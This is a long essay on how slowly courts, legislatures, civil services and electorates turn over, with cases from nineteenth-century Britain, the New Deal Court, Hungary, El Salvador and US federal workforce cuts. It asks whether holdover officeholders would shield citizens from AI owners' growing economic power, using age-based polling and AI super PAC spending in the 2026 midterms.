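The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the Supreme Court could not resist a determined national majority for long. In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), he calculated that presidents had appointed a new justice every 22 months on average over the Court's history, or about two per four-year term. A president had about a 1 in 5 chance of making an appointment within a year and a 3 in 4 chance within three years. Franklin Roosevelt waited four years for his first, which Dahl regarded as bad luck.

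Dahl concluded that the dominant views on the Supreme Court never differ for long from those of lawmaking majorities. If a nine-member court has a vacancy every 22 months, its members serve for 16.5 years on average. But a side that starts with three seats and fills every vacancy would need only about six years, less than two presidential terms, to gain a majority.

Dahl's calculation fitted the period before he wrote. Presidents from McKinley to Hoover appointed 21 justices in eight terms, and those justices served a median of 15 years, according to Brookings' *Changes in Supreme Court appointments*. The Court had six vacancies in the decade before Dahl's article, according to a New York Times column. But by September 2005, it had gone 11 years without a vacancy.

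Justices now stay much longer. According to Brookings' *Pack the Court?*, their median tenure was between 11 and 15 years until the 1950s, while six of the seven justices appointed between 1981 and 1994 served for more than 20. Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each served two terms but appointed only two justices, or one every four years, which is less than half the rate Dahl found.

The delay could grow further. The consultancy Oliver Wyman projects an average tenure of 35 years over the next century in *How longer lifespans are reshaping the Supreme Court*. A side with three seats would then wait almost 13 years for a majority. A projection that far ahead is very uncertain, and term-limit legislation could make it irrelevant. Even without a further increase, Dahl's "few years at most" already looks too short for the present Court.

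Justices can also choose when to leave. *Americans (And Some Justices) Agree*, from Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for term limits, argues that they now tend to stay until a president they agree with is in office. The other side then gains a seat only if such a justice dies or has to leave while its own president is in office. Assuming that justices leave at random therefore probably underestimates how long a new side would need to win over a hostile court.

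### When one office fills another

Delays add up when one institution appoints the members of another. Suppose 46 percent of voters support a new political side, and cohort replacement raises that by 0.4 percentage points a year, as in the earlier example with 2 percent turnover. The new side would reach half of the electorate in ten years. If it then took four years to win both the presidency and the Senate, and held three Supreme Court seats at that point, it would need another 9.5 years to gain a majority on the Court. The whole process would take about 24 years.

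The steps may overlap. A side with 46 percent support can win some elections, particularly if turnout or the distribution of seats favours it, and fill a few vacancies early. But another office can also block a new majority. After the 2026 election, Democrats control the Senate, which confirms justices, while a Republican president nominates them. Before the election, Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026) noted that a Democratic Senate could hold any vacancy open.

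The Supreme Court may have no vacancy to fill. Justice Samuel Alito confirmed in August that he would stay for another term, according to ABC News' *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court* (2026). George W. Bush appointed him in 2006, so the 2004 election still affects the Court more than two decades later.

The next presidential term begins in January 2029. If the winning side then held three of the nine Supreme Court seats and filled every later vacancy, it could expect a majority around the middle of 2038, assuming justices serve 26 years on average. A shift in the electorate in 2026 might therefore take 12 years to produce a new majority on the Court, unless a government added seats.

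Party leadership can change much sooner. Newly elected members of Congress vote on their party's leaders before taking office (Boston 25 News, *Dreams, desks and selfies*, 2026), so a large new class can help replace those leaders, or keep them, within weeks of an election. How long it takes to replace someone in a given office depends on who fills the position and how long the current holder can stay.

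### How this compares with AI forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will match people across most cognitive work range from the late 2020s to about 2050. The table's columns roughly cover this range, at 2, 12 and 24 years from January 2027.

If the transition were largely complete by January 2029, few people would have been replaced. About 97 percent of today's electorate would still be alive, and in the illustrative figures more than 90 percent of judges and career officials would still be in post. The House would have had only one more election. Premise 2 therefore holds on the fastest forecasts, at least as a claim about how many people remain. But control of the presidency and Congress could still change in that election, so holdovers in a closely divided legislature would offer much less protection than those on a court.

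But firms need time to reorganise around AI once it can do a job, and laws or customers might slow them down. If AI reached this level in 2029 and took another ten years to displace most paid work, the relevant period would be about 12 years. Most of the present House could be gone by then, while about 60 percent of judges and officials and 81 percent of the electorate would remain. The premise would still hold for voters, courts and civil services, but would be doubtful for legislatures and mostly false for party leaders.

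By the start of 2051, the electorate would be the only group to retain more than half of its present members. Most judges and officials would have been replaced, especially once their ages are taken into account. If economic power had shifted gradually over those 24 years, many of their successors would have entered office in an economy that AI had already changed. Premise 2 largely fails in this case, because institutions could change at about the same pace as the economy.

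A late transition could still be abrupt. AI might have only modest economic effects until the late 2040s and then displace most paid work within three years. Nearly everyone in office in 2050 would then have taken office before the displacement began, even if none of them had been in office in 2027. The premise depends on how long economic power takes to shift once the shift begins, which cannot be inferred from an arrival date alone. Forecasts of a late transition weaken the premise mainly to the extent that they include a long period of growing AI use beforehand.

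Replacing officeholders also doesn't immediately bring in people who grew up under the new order. The average age in recent US Senates has been in the low sixties, and someone who turns 18 in 2029 will turn 63 in 2074. If legislators' outlook depends on the economy in which they formed it, legislatures may take several decades to change even when their membership turns over quickly.

Parties and voters choose among people who already hold different views. A party that wanted legislators friendlier to AI owners could nominate 50-year-olds who already agreed with the owners, and they could take their seats after the next election. The party wouldn't have to wait for a generation that grew up with AI.

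## What happened when new economic power met officeholders of the old order

Premise 3 of the turnover argument is that nobody can speed up or stop replacement at will. In several historical cases, a newly powerful group wanted laws that officeholders from an earlier period opposed, and in some more recent cases, governments pushed officials out. In most of these cases, change came before ordinary departures had replaced the officeholders.

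### Landowners in industrial Britain

Britain's economy moved from land to industry over about a century. According to Rosser's *Businessmen in the House of Commons* (2009), agriculture, forestry and fishing produced £75.5 million in 1801, compared with £54.3 million for mining, manufacturing and building. By 1851 the industrial sector produced £179.5 million and the agricultural sector £106.5 million, and by 1901 industrial output was more than six times agricultural output.

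Landowners' share of political office fell much more slowly. The counts below come from *Did the political establishment change after 1830?* (2011), a history blog article that draws partly on older academic studies. They give only a rough trend, because the definition of the landed group varies between counts.

| Body and period | Group counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons, 1833 | Baronets and sons of peers | 217 of 658 | 33% |
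| House of Commons, 1841–47 | Landowners outside the peerage | 234 of 815 who sat at some point | 29% |
| House of Commons, 1880 | Baronets and sons of peers | 170 of 652 | 26% |
| House of Commons, 1885 | Landowners | not given | 16% |
| Cabinets, 1830–68 | Major landowners | 68 of 103 | 66% |
| Cabinets, 1868–86 | Landowners | 27 of 49 | 55% |
| Cabinets, 1886–1914 | Landowners | 49 of 101 | 49% |

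Rosser counts 160 MPs with direct business experience in the parliament of 1852 to 1857, about a quarter of the House of Commons. By 1885, 38 percent of MPs came from industry and commerce. But landowners still made up about half of cabinet ministers between 1886 and 1914, at least 35 years after industry had overtaken farming.

Hardly any MPs from 1833 still sat in 1880, yet the number of baronets and peers' sons among MPs had fallen by only about a fifth. (William Gladstone, who became prime minister again in 1880, was a rare exception to the turnover.) Long-serving MPs therefore don't explain why that number fell so slowly.

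The new members often came from the same families as the old ones. *Unbreakable Legacies?* (Van Coppenolle, 2024) reports that before the electoral reform of 1885, 43 percent of Conservative MPs and 37 percent of Liberal MPs had a relative who had served in Parliament before them. *Estimating Peerage Effects* (Besley, Dann and colleagues, 2025) matched about 10,500 MPs from 1831 onwards to family trees of the peerage. It finds that MPs with a titled parent or grandparent first won a seat at an average age of about 36, compared with 44 for everyone else, which gave them more time to build the seniority that leads to a cabinet post.

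Even doubling the electorate made surprisingly little difference. The Second Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to unskilled men in the towns, diluting the influence of existing voters. Berlinski and Dewan estimate that it increased the number of voters by 97 percent. In *The political consequences of franchise extension* (2011), they found that the reform affected electoral competition and candidate selection, but found no evidence that it changed support for the Liberals.

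In *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy*, Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle (2014) used the sudden jump in the electorate to separate the reform's effect on who held office from that of other differences between constituencies. They found that the reform had no causal effect on the aristocracy's political role. This broadly supports Laski's earlier claim in *The Personnel of the English Cabinet, 1801–1924* (1928).

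New constituency boundaries had more effect. In 1885 Parliament abolished constituencies with fewer than 15,000 inhabitants, which affected 15 percent of sitting MPs. Van Coppenolle compared MPs whose constituencies were just below this cutoff with those just above it. She found little evidence that abolition hurt the MPs' own chances at the next election, but relatives of the affected MPs were less likely to enter the Commons over the next few decades. She thinks the reform broke up local political networks that an MP could otherwise have passed on to his family.

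Historians disagree about how much landowners' hold on office mattered, a dispute Rosser describes. Harold Perkin argued that the business class had become dominant by the mid-nineteenth century because its values had spread, even though landowners still held many of the posts. Tom Nairn and Martin Wiener thought businessmen had instead adapted to the landed elite. The two groups certainly merged to some extent. People from neither great estates nor the gentry made up 10 percent of new peers at the start of Victoria's reign and 43 percent by 1911. If Perkin was right, policy did not lag far behind the economy, even though the makeup of officeholders did.

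### The Corn Laws and the right to vote

The repeal of the Corn Laws is the best evidence that policy could change before officeholders were replaced. The laws taxed imported grain, which kept up the price of British grain and therefore the rents farmers could pay their landlords. Manufacturers wanted cheaper food for their workers and more trade with countries that exported grain. The House of Commons elected in 1841 had a Conservative majority that supported the Corn Laws, and as late as June 1845 it voted down a motion for repeal by about two to one. In May 1846, without a general election in between, the same House voted for repeal by 327 to 229.

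The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, had changed his position, and about a third of Conservative MPs followed him. They voted with the opposition to pass the bill, and the House of Lords accepted it in June. Famine in Ireland had made a tax on food harder to defend, and manufacturers had campaigned nationally against it for years. Peel also made the change less abrupt by phasing out most of the duty over three years. His government fell within days of the bill passing, and the Conservatives did not win another Commons majority until 1874.

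Some landowners may also have had less to lose than before. Of the 166 heads of landowning families who sat in that parliament, 26 had active business interests and many more were directors of railways, insurance companies or banks. An MP with railway shares could lose rent from cheaper grain but gain from the extra trade. But this explanation has limits. Lubenow notes in *The Class Struggle and The House of Commons* that comparisons of MPs' social class with their votes in the Corn Law crisis have not shown that class predicted votes.

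Similarly, a Conservative government carried the Second Reform Act in 1867, a year after the Liberals had failed to pass a reform bill. Carlisle's *On the Second Reform Act, 1867* compares it to the repeal of the Corn Laws, another reform that conservative politicians managed when their more progressive opponents could not. AI owners might likewise get further with a leader known for defending workers than with an open ally, since the usual opponents of concessions would be in that leader's own party.

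*Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) uses 300 parliamentary votes between 1830 and 1918 to estimate the share of men each MP thought should have the vote. From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals favoured a franchise more than 50 percentage points larger than Conservatives did. Landowners differed from otherwise similar MPs by only about 3 points. If landowners had fallen from a third of the House to a sixth and nothing else had changed, the average MP's preferred franchise would therefore have risen by about half a point.

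Basu and colleagues found other reasons for delay. MPs from constituencies with very unequal earnings wanted a narrower franchise, probably because poorer voters there would have demanded more redistribution. The Liberal leadership controlled much of the parliamentary agenda and held back reforms that most Liberal MPs already supported. A researcher who looked only at how long MPs stayed in office would wrongly attribute these delays to slow turnover.

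Their method gives each MP one fixed preference for his whole career, so it can't directly detect anyone changing his mind. Instead, they checked how well these preferences predicted each vote. The preferences explained almost 80% of the variation in June 1914 but 50% in June 1917, when Parliament was debating universal male suffrage. Most of the English and Welsh Conservatives who had not supported reform in 1909 now voted for universal male suffrage or something close to it, at about the same rate as Conservatives who had first entered the House after 1910.

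During the First World War, the government introduced conscription in 1916 and faced strikes in the spring of 1917, soon after a revolution in Russia. Basu and colleagues argue that this made it riskier to exclude poorer men from politics. The same MPs therefore gave way on an issue their party had resisted for decades, at a time when the state badly needed soldiers and workers.

### The threat to create peers

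Waiting for members to die would not have changed the House of Lords, because most had inherited their seats and would pass them to their heirs. The Lords could also block almost any bill. In July 1884 they held up an extension of the vote until the parties negotiated new constituency boundaries, and in 1909 they rejected a Liberal budget that included new taxes on land.

H. H. Asquith's government overcame the House of Lords by threatening to add members to it. The government stayed in office through two general elections in 1910 with the support of allied parties, and obtained King George V's promise to create as many new peers as it needed. Asquith had a list of about 250 possible peers. In August 1911 the Lords passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114, with many of its opponents abstaining and a few voting for it. The Act removed the Lords' veto over money bills and let the Commons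 override them on most other bills after about two years.

The same threat, to create new peers, had helped pass the Great Reform Act in 1832. In March 1831 a House of Commons elected under the old rules had voted by a majority of one to reform itself. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, find that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important part in that vote, and that some MPs backed reform because it was politically expedient. The Lords resisted until 1832, when William IV agreed to create peers if necessary. Enough opposing peers then stayed away for the Act to pass.

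The threat worked both times, and the king never had to add the peers. The Lords' veto was the main cause of delay, and the Parliament Act weakened it without changing the membership. Conservatives kept dominating the Lords for decades but could no longer stop a Commons majority willing to wait two years. Parliament removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers in 1999.

### The New Deal Court

The US Supreme Court resisted Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal for about two years. In 1935 and 1936 it struck down the main programme for supporting farm prices and the National Industrial Recovery Act, which had let industries draw up codes on wages, hours and competition. It also struck down New York's minimum wage for women, by 5 votes to 4. Here the holdover justices were mostly protecting employers and property owners from an elected majority.

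Roosevelt had no Supreme Court vacancy to fill in his first term. In November 1936 he won 46 of the 48 states, and the following February he proposed to add one justice for every sitting justice over 70 who did not retire, up to six. Six justices were already over 70, so he could have enlarged the Court from nine to fifteen almost at once.

The Court's rulings changed before its membership did. On 29 March 1937 it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women by 5 to 4, because Justice Owen Roberts had switched sides since the New York case ten months earlier. Two weeks later, he joined another 5–4 majority in upholding the National Labor Relations Act, which protected workers' right to form unions.

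Roosevelt's plan can't explain the first of those votes, since the justices had voted privately on the Washington case in December 1936, before he announced the plan, but the size of his election victory might. Roberts may also have changed his mind less than it seemed. In 1934 he had written an opinion upholding the regulation of milk prices, and he later said that New York's lawyers had not asked the Court to overrule the precedent against them. Historians still disagree about how much weight to give politics and law.

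Congress didn't pass the plan. In March 1937, Congress allowed justices to retire on full pay, and in May Willis Van Devanter, one of the four most reliable opponents of the New Deal, announced that he would leave. The Court's friendlier rulings and the coming vacancy made the bill seem less necessary, and many Democrats had always regarded it as an attack on the Court's independence. The Senate sent it back to committee in July by 70 to 20, even though Roosevelt's party held more than three-quarters of the seats.

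Seven Supreme Court justices then left between June 1937 and July 1941. A nine-member court with an average tenure of 26 years would normally lose one or two in that time. Most who left were old, and new retirement terms made leaving easier for some of them. Roosevelt's appointees went well beyond Justice Roberts's compromises. In 1942 the Court unanimously upheld federal limits on wheat that a farmer grew for use on his own farm.

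Ordinary turnover therefore secured the new direction after the Court had already changed course. The lack of early vacancies only partly explains the original delay. All nine justices, including those most sympathetic to Roosevelt, had voted against the National Industrial Recovery Act, so he would probably have lost that case even with a few early appointments, and Congress had to write narrower laws.

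### Judges in Hungary and El Salvador

Hungary and El Salvador show how easily a government with a large enough majority can remove judges, though new economic power wasn't the main cause in either country.

Hungary's Fidesz party won about 53 percent of the party-list vote in 2010, which the electoral system turned into more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without help from any other party. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 members to 15 and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, starting in January 2012. Judges who had already reached 62 had to leave by the end of June, and those who reached it during 2012 by the end of the year. Eight years' worth of retirements therefore fell in one year, forcing out roughly 270 judges, about a tenth of the judiciary.

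The government argued that it was bringing judges into line with other workers and opening up posts for younger lawyers. Hungary's Constitutional Court annulled the rule in July 2012, but by then many of the judges had gone. In November the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the government's aims could be legitimate, but ruled that such an abrupt change was unjustified age discrimination. A new law in 2013 phased in a retirement age of 65 over ten years and allowed the judges who had left to return, but former court leaders could get their old positions back only if nobody else had filled them. Many judges took compensation instead of returning.

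President Nayib Bukele's party won 56 of the 84 seats in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly in February 2021, exactly the two-thirds it needed to appoint and dismiss senior judges. When the new assembly met on 1 May, it dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, and replaced them the same day. On 31 August it passed a law that forced judges to retire if they were over 60 or had served for 30 years, which covered about a third of the country's judges. The Supreme Court could make exceptions, so judges who wanted to stay depended on a court that the assembly had just reshaped.

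No foreign court reversed these dismissals in time to affect what followed. A few days after the August law, the new constitutional chamber ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, though earlier judges had held that the constitution forbade it. In 2025 the assembly removed the limit on presidential terms altogether. Premise 3 had failed in both directions within a few years, since replacing judges faster had made it possible to stop turnover in the presidency.

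### The US federal workforce

Governments can also cut civil servants without replacing them. In early 2025 the Trump administration offered most federal civilian employees several months of pay if they agreed to resign, and about 154,000 accepted. It also dismissed thousands of recent hires, who had fewer legal protections, and closed or shrank several agencies. The Office of Personnel Management reported that about 317,000 employees left the federal government in 2025 and about 68,000 were hired.

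The workforce had been about 2.3 million, so nearly 14 percent left in a year. At the illustrative rate of 4 percent a year for a career civil service, the same turnover would take more than three years. This comparison exaggerates the policy's effect, because some of these people would have retired or changed jobs anyway. The agency described the great majority of departures as voluntary, although some employees who took the offer expected to lose their jobs if they refused.

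Legal protections slowed the cuts by months. Unions and others sued, and judges ordered agencies to take back many of the dismissed recent hires and temporarily blocked plans for mass layoffs. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let agencies resume planning the layoffs while the case continued. Economic interest also kept some employees with families and mortgages from leaving, but it made several months of guaranteed pay attractive too.

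In this case, unlike that of the Hungarian judges, the government did not fill most of the empty posts. The remaining officials are mainly holdovers, and their average outlook may not have changed much, since the offer to resign appealed to people close to retirement while the dismissals fell on the newest staff. But a smaller group of holdovers can do less to check or delay what political appointees want, particularly if AI takes over the work of those who left.

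### What a group needs to force turnover

To force turnover, a group must control whoever decides an institution's size or the terms on which its members leave. How much control that takes depends on the rules. Two-thirds of a single chamber was enough in Hungary and El Salvador, while Asquith needed the king's agreement. An ordinary act of Congress can change the size of the US Supreme Court, but it must pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and under current Senate rules it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. A president can do much more alone within the executive branch.

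A group with enough nominal allies can still fail, as Roosevelt did. His party's senators had their own voters and views about the Court, and he could not easily punish them for voting against him. Bukele's legislators, by contrast, owed their seats largely to his popularity. The group also needs its changes to take hold before anyone else can reverse them. The EU court ruled against Hungary within a year of the lower retirement age for judges taking effect, which is quick for a court, but replacements were already doing some of the old judges' jobs.

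Replacements also have to be available. Finding six reliable lawyers for a court is easy, and Asquith could list 250 potential peers, but a government that wanted to replace a million officials would struggle to find enough loyal ones and could more easily cut the posts.

Wealth alone gives AI owners none of these powers. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, probably came closest. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to support Donald Trump, and in early 2025 he led the team that pushed many of the workforce cuts. But he depended on Trump's authority throughout. He left the government at the end of May 2025, and the two men were quarrelling in public within a week. His money and his alliance with Trump had given him a role in forced turnover, but he could lose it as soon as the president's interests or mood changed.

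A more lasting route would be through a party that wins elections for other reasons. Many Hungarians in 2010 wanted to punish an unpopular government, and Salvadorans in 2021 were backing a popular president. Probably few voters in either country were mainly concerned with when judges should retire. A party that won on prices or crime could reshape a court or a regulator to suit AI owners, especially if they were its main donors or their companies paid a large share of the state's taxes. Rivalry between the owners would make this harder, since a firm that sells access to its models might want quite different judges from one that gives them away.

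The outcome would probably differ a great deal between countries. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, compare AI to the Black Death, which made labour scarce across Europe. Lords in the east used their power to cap workers' pay, and serfdom grew stronger, while western lords did not, and feudalism weakened. Nagar and Eaves take the example from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that a large shock can magnify small differences between institutions. If the same is true of AI, it will matter a lot whether a country lets one election winner rewrite the rules for its courts and civil service or requires several separately chosen bodies to agree.

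The half-life of an institution is therefore a poor guide to how long it could resist a determined majority. A court with a half-life of 18 years might hold out only until the next election that gives one side the power to enlarge it, and its judges might start to give way before that, as the Lords did in 1911 with their membership intact. Opponents of AI owners could use these methods too. The Liberals used them against landowners, and a government that wanted to tax or restrain AI owners could use them against judges who stood in its way.

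## Would the people now in place protect citizens?

Premise 4 of the turnover argument is that holdovers would use their positions to protect citizens. People often assume this without arguing for it, perhaps because a slower shift of power sounds safer for anyone who could lose from it. But slow institutions also delay laws that citizens might want, and they don't slow changes that need no new law.

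### What slow turnover blocks

The turnover argument fits best when AI owners would need new legislation to remove a protection citizens already have. For example, American law makes large employers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If AI owners wanted to repeal that protection, Congress would have to pass a bill, and holdovers who support the law could vote no.

Suppose instead that citizens want a new protection, such as a tax on AI profits to fund an income for people who can't find work. They would need the votes of the same holdovers, many of whom formed their views when most adults could earn a living and may see no need for one. Slow turnover would make citizens wait longer for the protection.

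Other gains in power need no decision by any officeholder. For example, a company that replaces 5,000 employees with cheaper AI keeps much of what it used to pay them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks AI companies could absorb much of the energy and logistics industries, and could eventually hurt a country or a rival firm by cutting off software it depends on. Regulators might stop some of these acquisitions under existing competition law, but a company usually doesn't need permission to withhold its software.

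Carvalho also argues that elites who no longer depended on workers would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a basic income for people who lost their jobs. Holdovers could do much more to protect public education than to secure a basic income, because dismantling public education would require many votes by legislatures and school boards, while a basic income can be withheld without a vote.

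The political scientist Jacob Hacker described a similar problem, policy drift, in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). Policy drift occurs when a law's effects change because circumstances change and the law does not. Hacker argued that American social programmes had survived most attempts to cut them but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, as jobs became less secure and fewer employers offered health insurance. Opponents who lacked the votes to repeal a programme could still block attempts to update it. The federal minimum wage, for example, reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 fifteen years later, when prices were about 46 percent higher, so it bought almost a third less.

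AI could cause drift in much larger programmes. Social Security, the American state pension, gets about nine-tenths of its income from a 12.4 percent wage tax split between employers and workers. A job that pays $50,000 brings in $6,200 a year. If the employer replaces the worker with an AI system, the programme loses that $6,200 without anyone voting to cut it. Unemployment insurance generally covers only people who have recently earned wages, so a graduate who never finds a first job gets nothing.

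Existing law doesn't always favour AI owners. Where a statute lets only licensed doctors prescribe drugs, an AI company needs a new law before its system can do so, and holdovers can refuse to pass one. Data centres often need local permits. Some AI owners also want Congress to override state AI laws, which would require Congress to pass a law. Slow turnover therefore helps whoever is content with existing law, and who that is varies by issue. But to protect citizens against drift, holdovers would have to keep passing new laws.

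### Views of AI by age

Whether holdovers would pass such laws depends partly on whether they are friendlier to AI owners than their successors would be. There is little survey evidence on officeholders, but surveys of the public give some idea of how the generations differ. The table compares the youngest and oldest adults, using *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* by McClain and Park (2026), Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and polls by CBS News (2026) and Fox News. The Fox poll dates from December 2025 and the others from February to July 2026.

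| View | Survey and sample size | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | McClain and Park, 3,488 | 55% | 59% |
| AI's impact on society over the next 20 years will be negative | Pew Research Center, 5,119 | 48% | 35% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 | 74% | 70% |
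| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 | 70% | 57% |
| AI companies encourage AI's use to give themselves more power | CBS News, 2,064 | 71% | 79% |
| AI will increase income inequality over the next five years | Fox News, 1,001 voters | 54% | 33% |

The question about regulation is the closest to premise 4, and old and young differ on it by only four points. The Annenberg survey included only 213 adults under 30 and 289 aged 65 or over, so a gap of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, replacing 2 percent of the electorate a year would move the electorate's average view by less than one point in a decade.

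On the other questions, the age gap runs in different directions. Younger adults expect more harm to society and more inequality, while older adults are more suspicious of the companies' motives. In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 adults, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65 percent of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of people aged 40 and over. But Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 48 percent of people aged 65 and over do not trust AI at all, roughly double the rate among Millennials. These results may be compatible, because someone can trust a chatbot with everyday questions while expecting AI to damage the job market, and two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with less than a quarter of those 65 and over.

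The gaps are also changing quickly. In 2023, 61 percent of the oldest group and 42 percent of the youngest were more concerned than excited about AI. McClain and Park show that this 19-point gap had shrunk to four points by 2026, almost entirely because the young had become more worried. Some of their worry may be an age effect. People starting their careers have more reason to fear for entry-level jobs, so the worry could fade once they are established.

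It is also unclear how younger voters would act on their worry about AI. In the Fox poll, voters aged 65 and over preferred that Congress oversee AI. Younger voters preferred the tech industry, even though they were more likely to expect AI to widen inequality. Perhaps they have less confidence in Congress. This evidence does not show whether replacing older voters with younger ones would make the electorate friendlier to AI owners or tougher on them.

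### Do older voters have less to lose?

People of different ages could agree about regulation and still have very different financial interests. In Annenberg's February and March 2026 survey of 1,330 people, 44 percent of those aged 30 to 49 were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Only 8 percent of those 65 and over were worried about this, mainly because 73 percent of that age group were not working.

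Older people also own most of the assets that could gain from AI. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, median net worth was $409,900 for households headed by someone aged 65 to 74 and $39,000 for those headed by someone under 35. The Fed's Distributional Financial Accounts show that households headed by someone 55 or over hold about four-fifths of the shares and mutual funds that households own, while those headed by someone under 40 hold less than a tenth. If AI lowered wages and raised profits, a retired couple with a large portfolio could grow richer while their grandchildren lost income.

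But most retired people don't have a large portfolio. The wealthiest tenth of American households own around nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so the typical retiree benefits much less from rising profits than the age averages suggest. Most retirees also depend at least partly on Social Security. Their benefits rise with prices after they retire, so falling wages would not cut their payments directly. But if taxes on wages no longer raised enough to cover benefits, Congress would have to find the money elsewhere or let benefits fall. People in their fifties are more exposed to falling wages, because a new retiree's starting benefit depends on average wages.

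Self-interest may shape views on sharing AI's profits more than views on regulating AI. JUST Capital, a non-profit that surveys the public about corporate behaviour, found that 65 percent of Americans think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Support was 78 to 80 percent among people aged 25 to 44. If they make up about a third of adults, support among everyone else is about 58 percent, still a majority. Most age groups prefer a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest lean towards public ownership stakes and similar arrangements.

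Most of the votes for legislators come from the older groups. *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (WHYY, 2026) reports that only about 1 in 10 voters in the 2026 midterms were under 30. Even a legislator who faithfully represented her voters would therefore be representing people who depend less on wages than adults as a whole do.

### The argument over gerontocracy

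Critics of gerontocracy, or rule by the old, make a related argument about American politics in general. The legal historian Samuel Moyn thinks people focus too much on the age of politicians. In *Why we need to break the grip of 'oldigarchy'*, he points out that a young politician may behave much like an old one if the voters and donors are old. He puts the median age of actual voters at about 52, rising to 65 in primaries. He thinks such an electorate would rather preserve things than renovate them, and lets long-term problems get worse. His remedies include age limits for office, a stronger political voice for younger voters and policies that move wealth between generations. But he opposes cuts to Social Security, and argues that the old will give up some of their power only if society offers them more support, including long-term care.

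Some of Moyn's evidence is old. He says the median wealth of households headed by adults under 35 fell by 68 percent in the two decades or so around 2000. In the Federal Reserve's survey, that median more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, adjusted for inflation, though from a low base. The gap between old and young is still very large, but it hasn't been widening steadily.

In *American Gerontocracy, Explained*, Munger (2024) gives a reason why an ageing political system might respond slowly to AI even if every older official meant well. Governments need spare money, staff and attention to deal with new problems, and he argues that the United States has committed too much of all three to arrangements that suited the baby boomers and the postwar economy. The organisations that boomers built will also outlive them, so the boomers' deaths alone would not free up those resources. Munger accepts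 that he can't prove this to the highest statistical standards. Commenters on the article pointed out that other Western countries have similar age profiles but younger leaders, which suggests that American institutions are partly to blame.

Few people defend rule by the old as such. Moyn mentions one writer who claimed that gerontocracy had served America well, but changed his mind because of President Biden's decline. The better defence is that experience helps legislators resist pressure. Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 American states about the effects of term limits. They found that limits had almost no effect on the kinds of people who won office. But term-limited legislators paid less attention to their districts, and power moved from legislative leaders to governors and the bureaucracy. If the same happened in Congress, faster turnover could weaken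 citizens' representatives and strengthen the executive branch.

This is an argument for long service more than for old age, since a 50-year-old can have spent 20 years in a legislature. Experience also helps a legislator do whatever she already wants, including protecting a friendly industry.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI owners don't need to wait for the people now in place to leave if they can win them over. In 2026 they tried to influence Congress through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

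AI owners were funding both main networks, which disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future favours light federal regulation. It had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders, according to Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit in that network, although Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's money came with a condition that it not be spent on elections.

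Leading the Future's candidates won most of their races, but many were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. When NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* appeared, 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress had won and two races were undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

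The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, despite $4.8 million from a committee closely linked to Leading the Future. Money may work better in primaries that few people follow. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes a Montana candidate who lost a Republican primary after a super PAC spent $877,000 on his opponent. But he lost by 30 points, so the advertising probably wasn't decisive.

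Winning candidates don't necessarily do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, was closer to the group's position. He said he had concerns about AI but stressed American innovation and competitiveness. These cases don't show that the money changed anyone's mind, since the group may have picked people who already agreed with it.

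The group also helped friendly incumbents stay in office. When it backed Representative Jay Obernolte in his California primary, it spoke of "standing behind proven legislative champions", as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported. If legislators like him keep their seats for decades, slow turnover benefits the industry.

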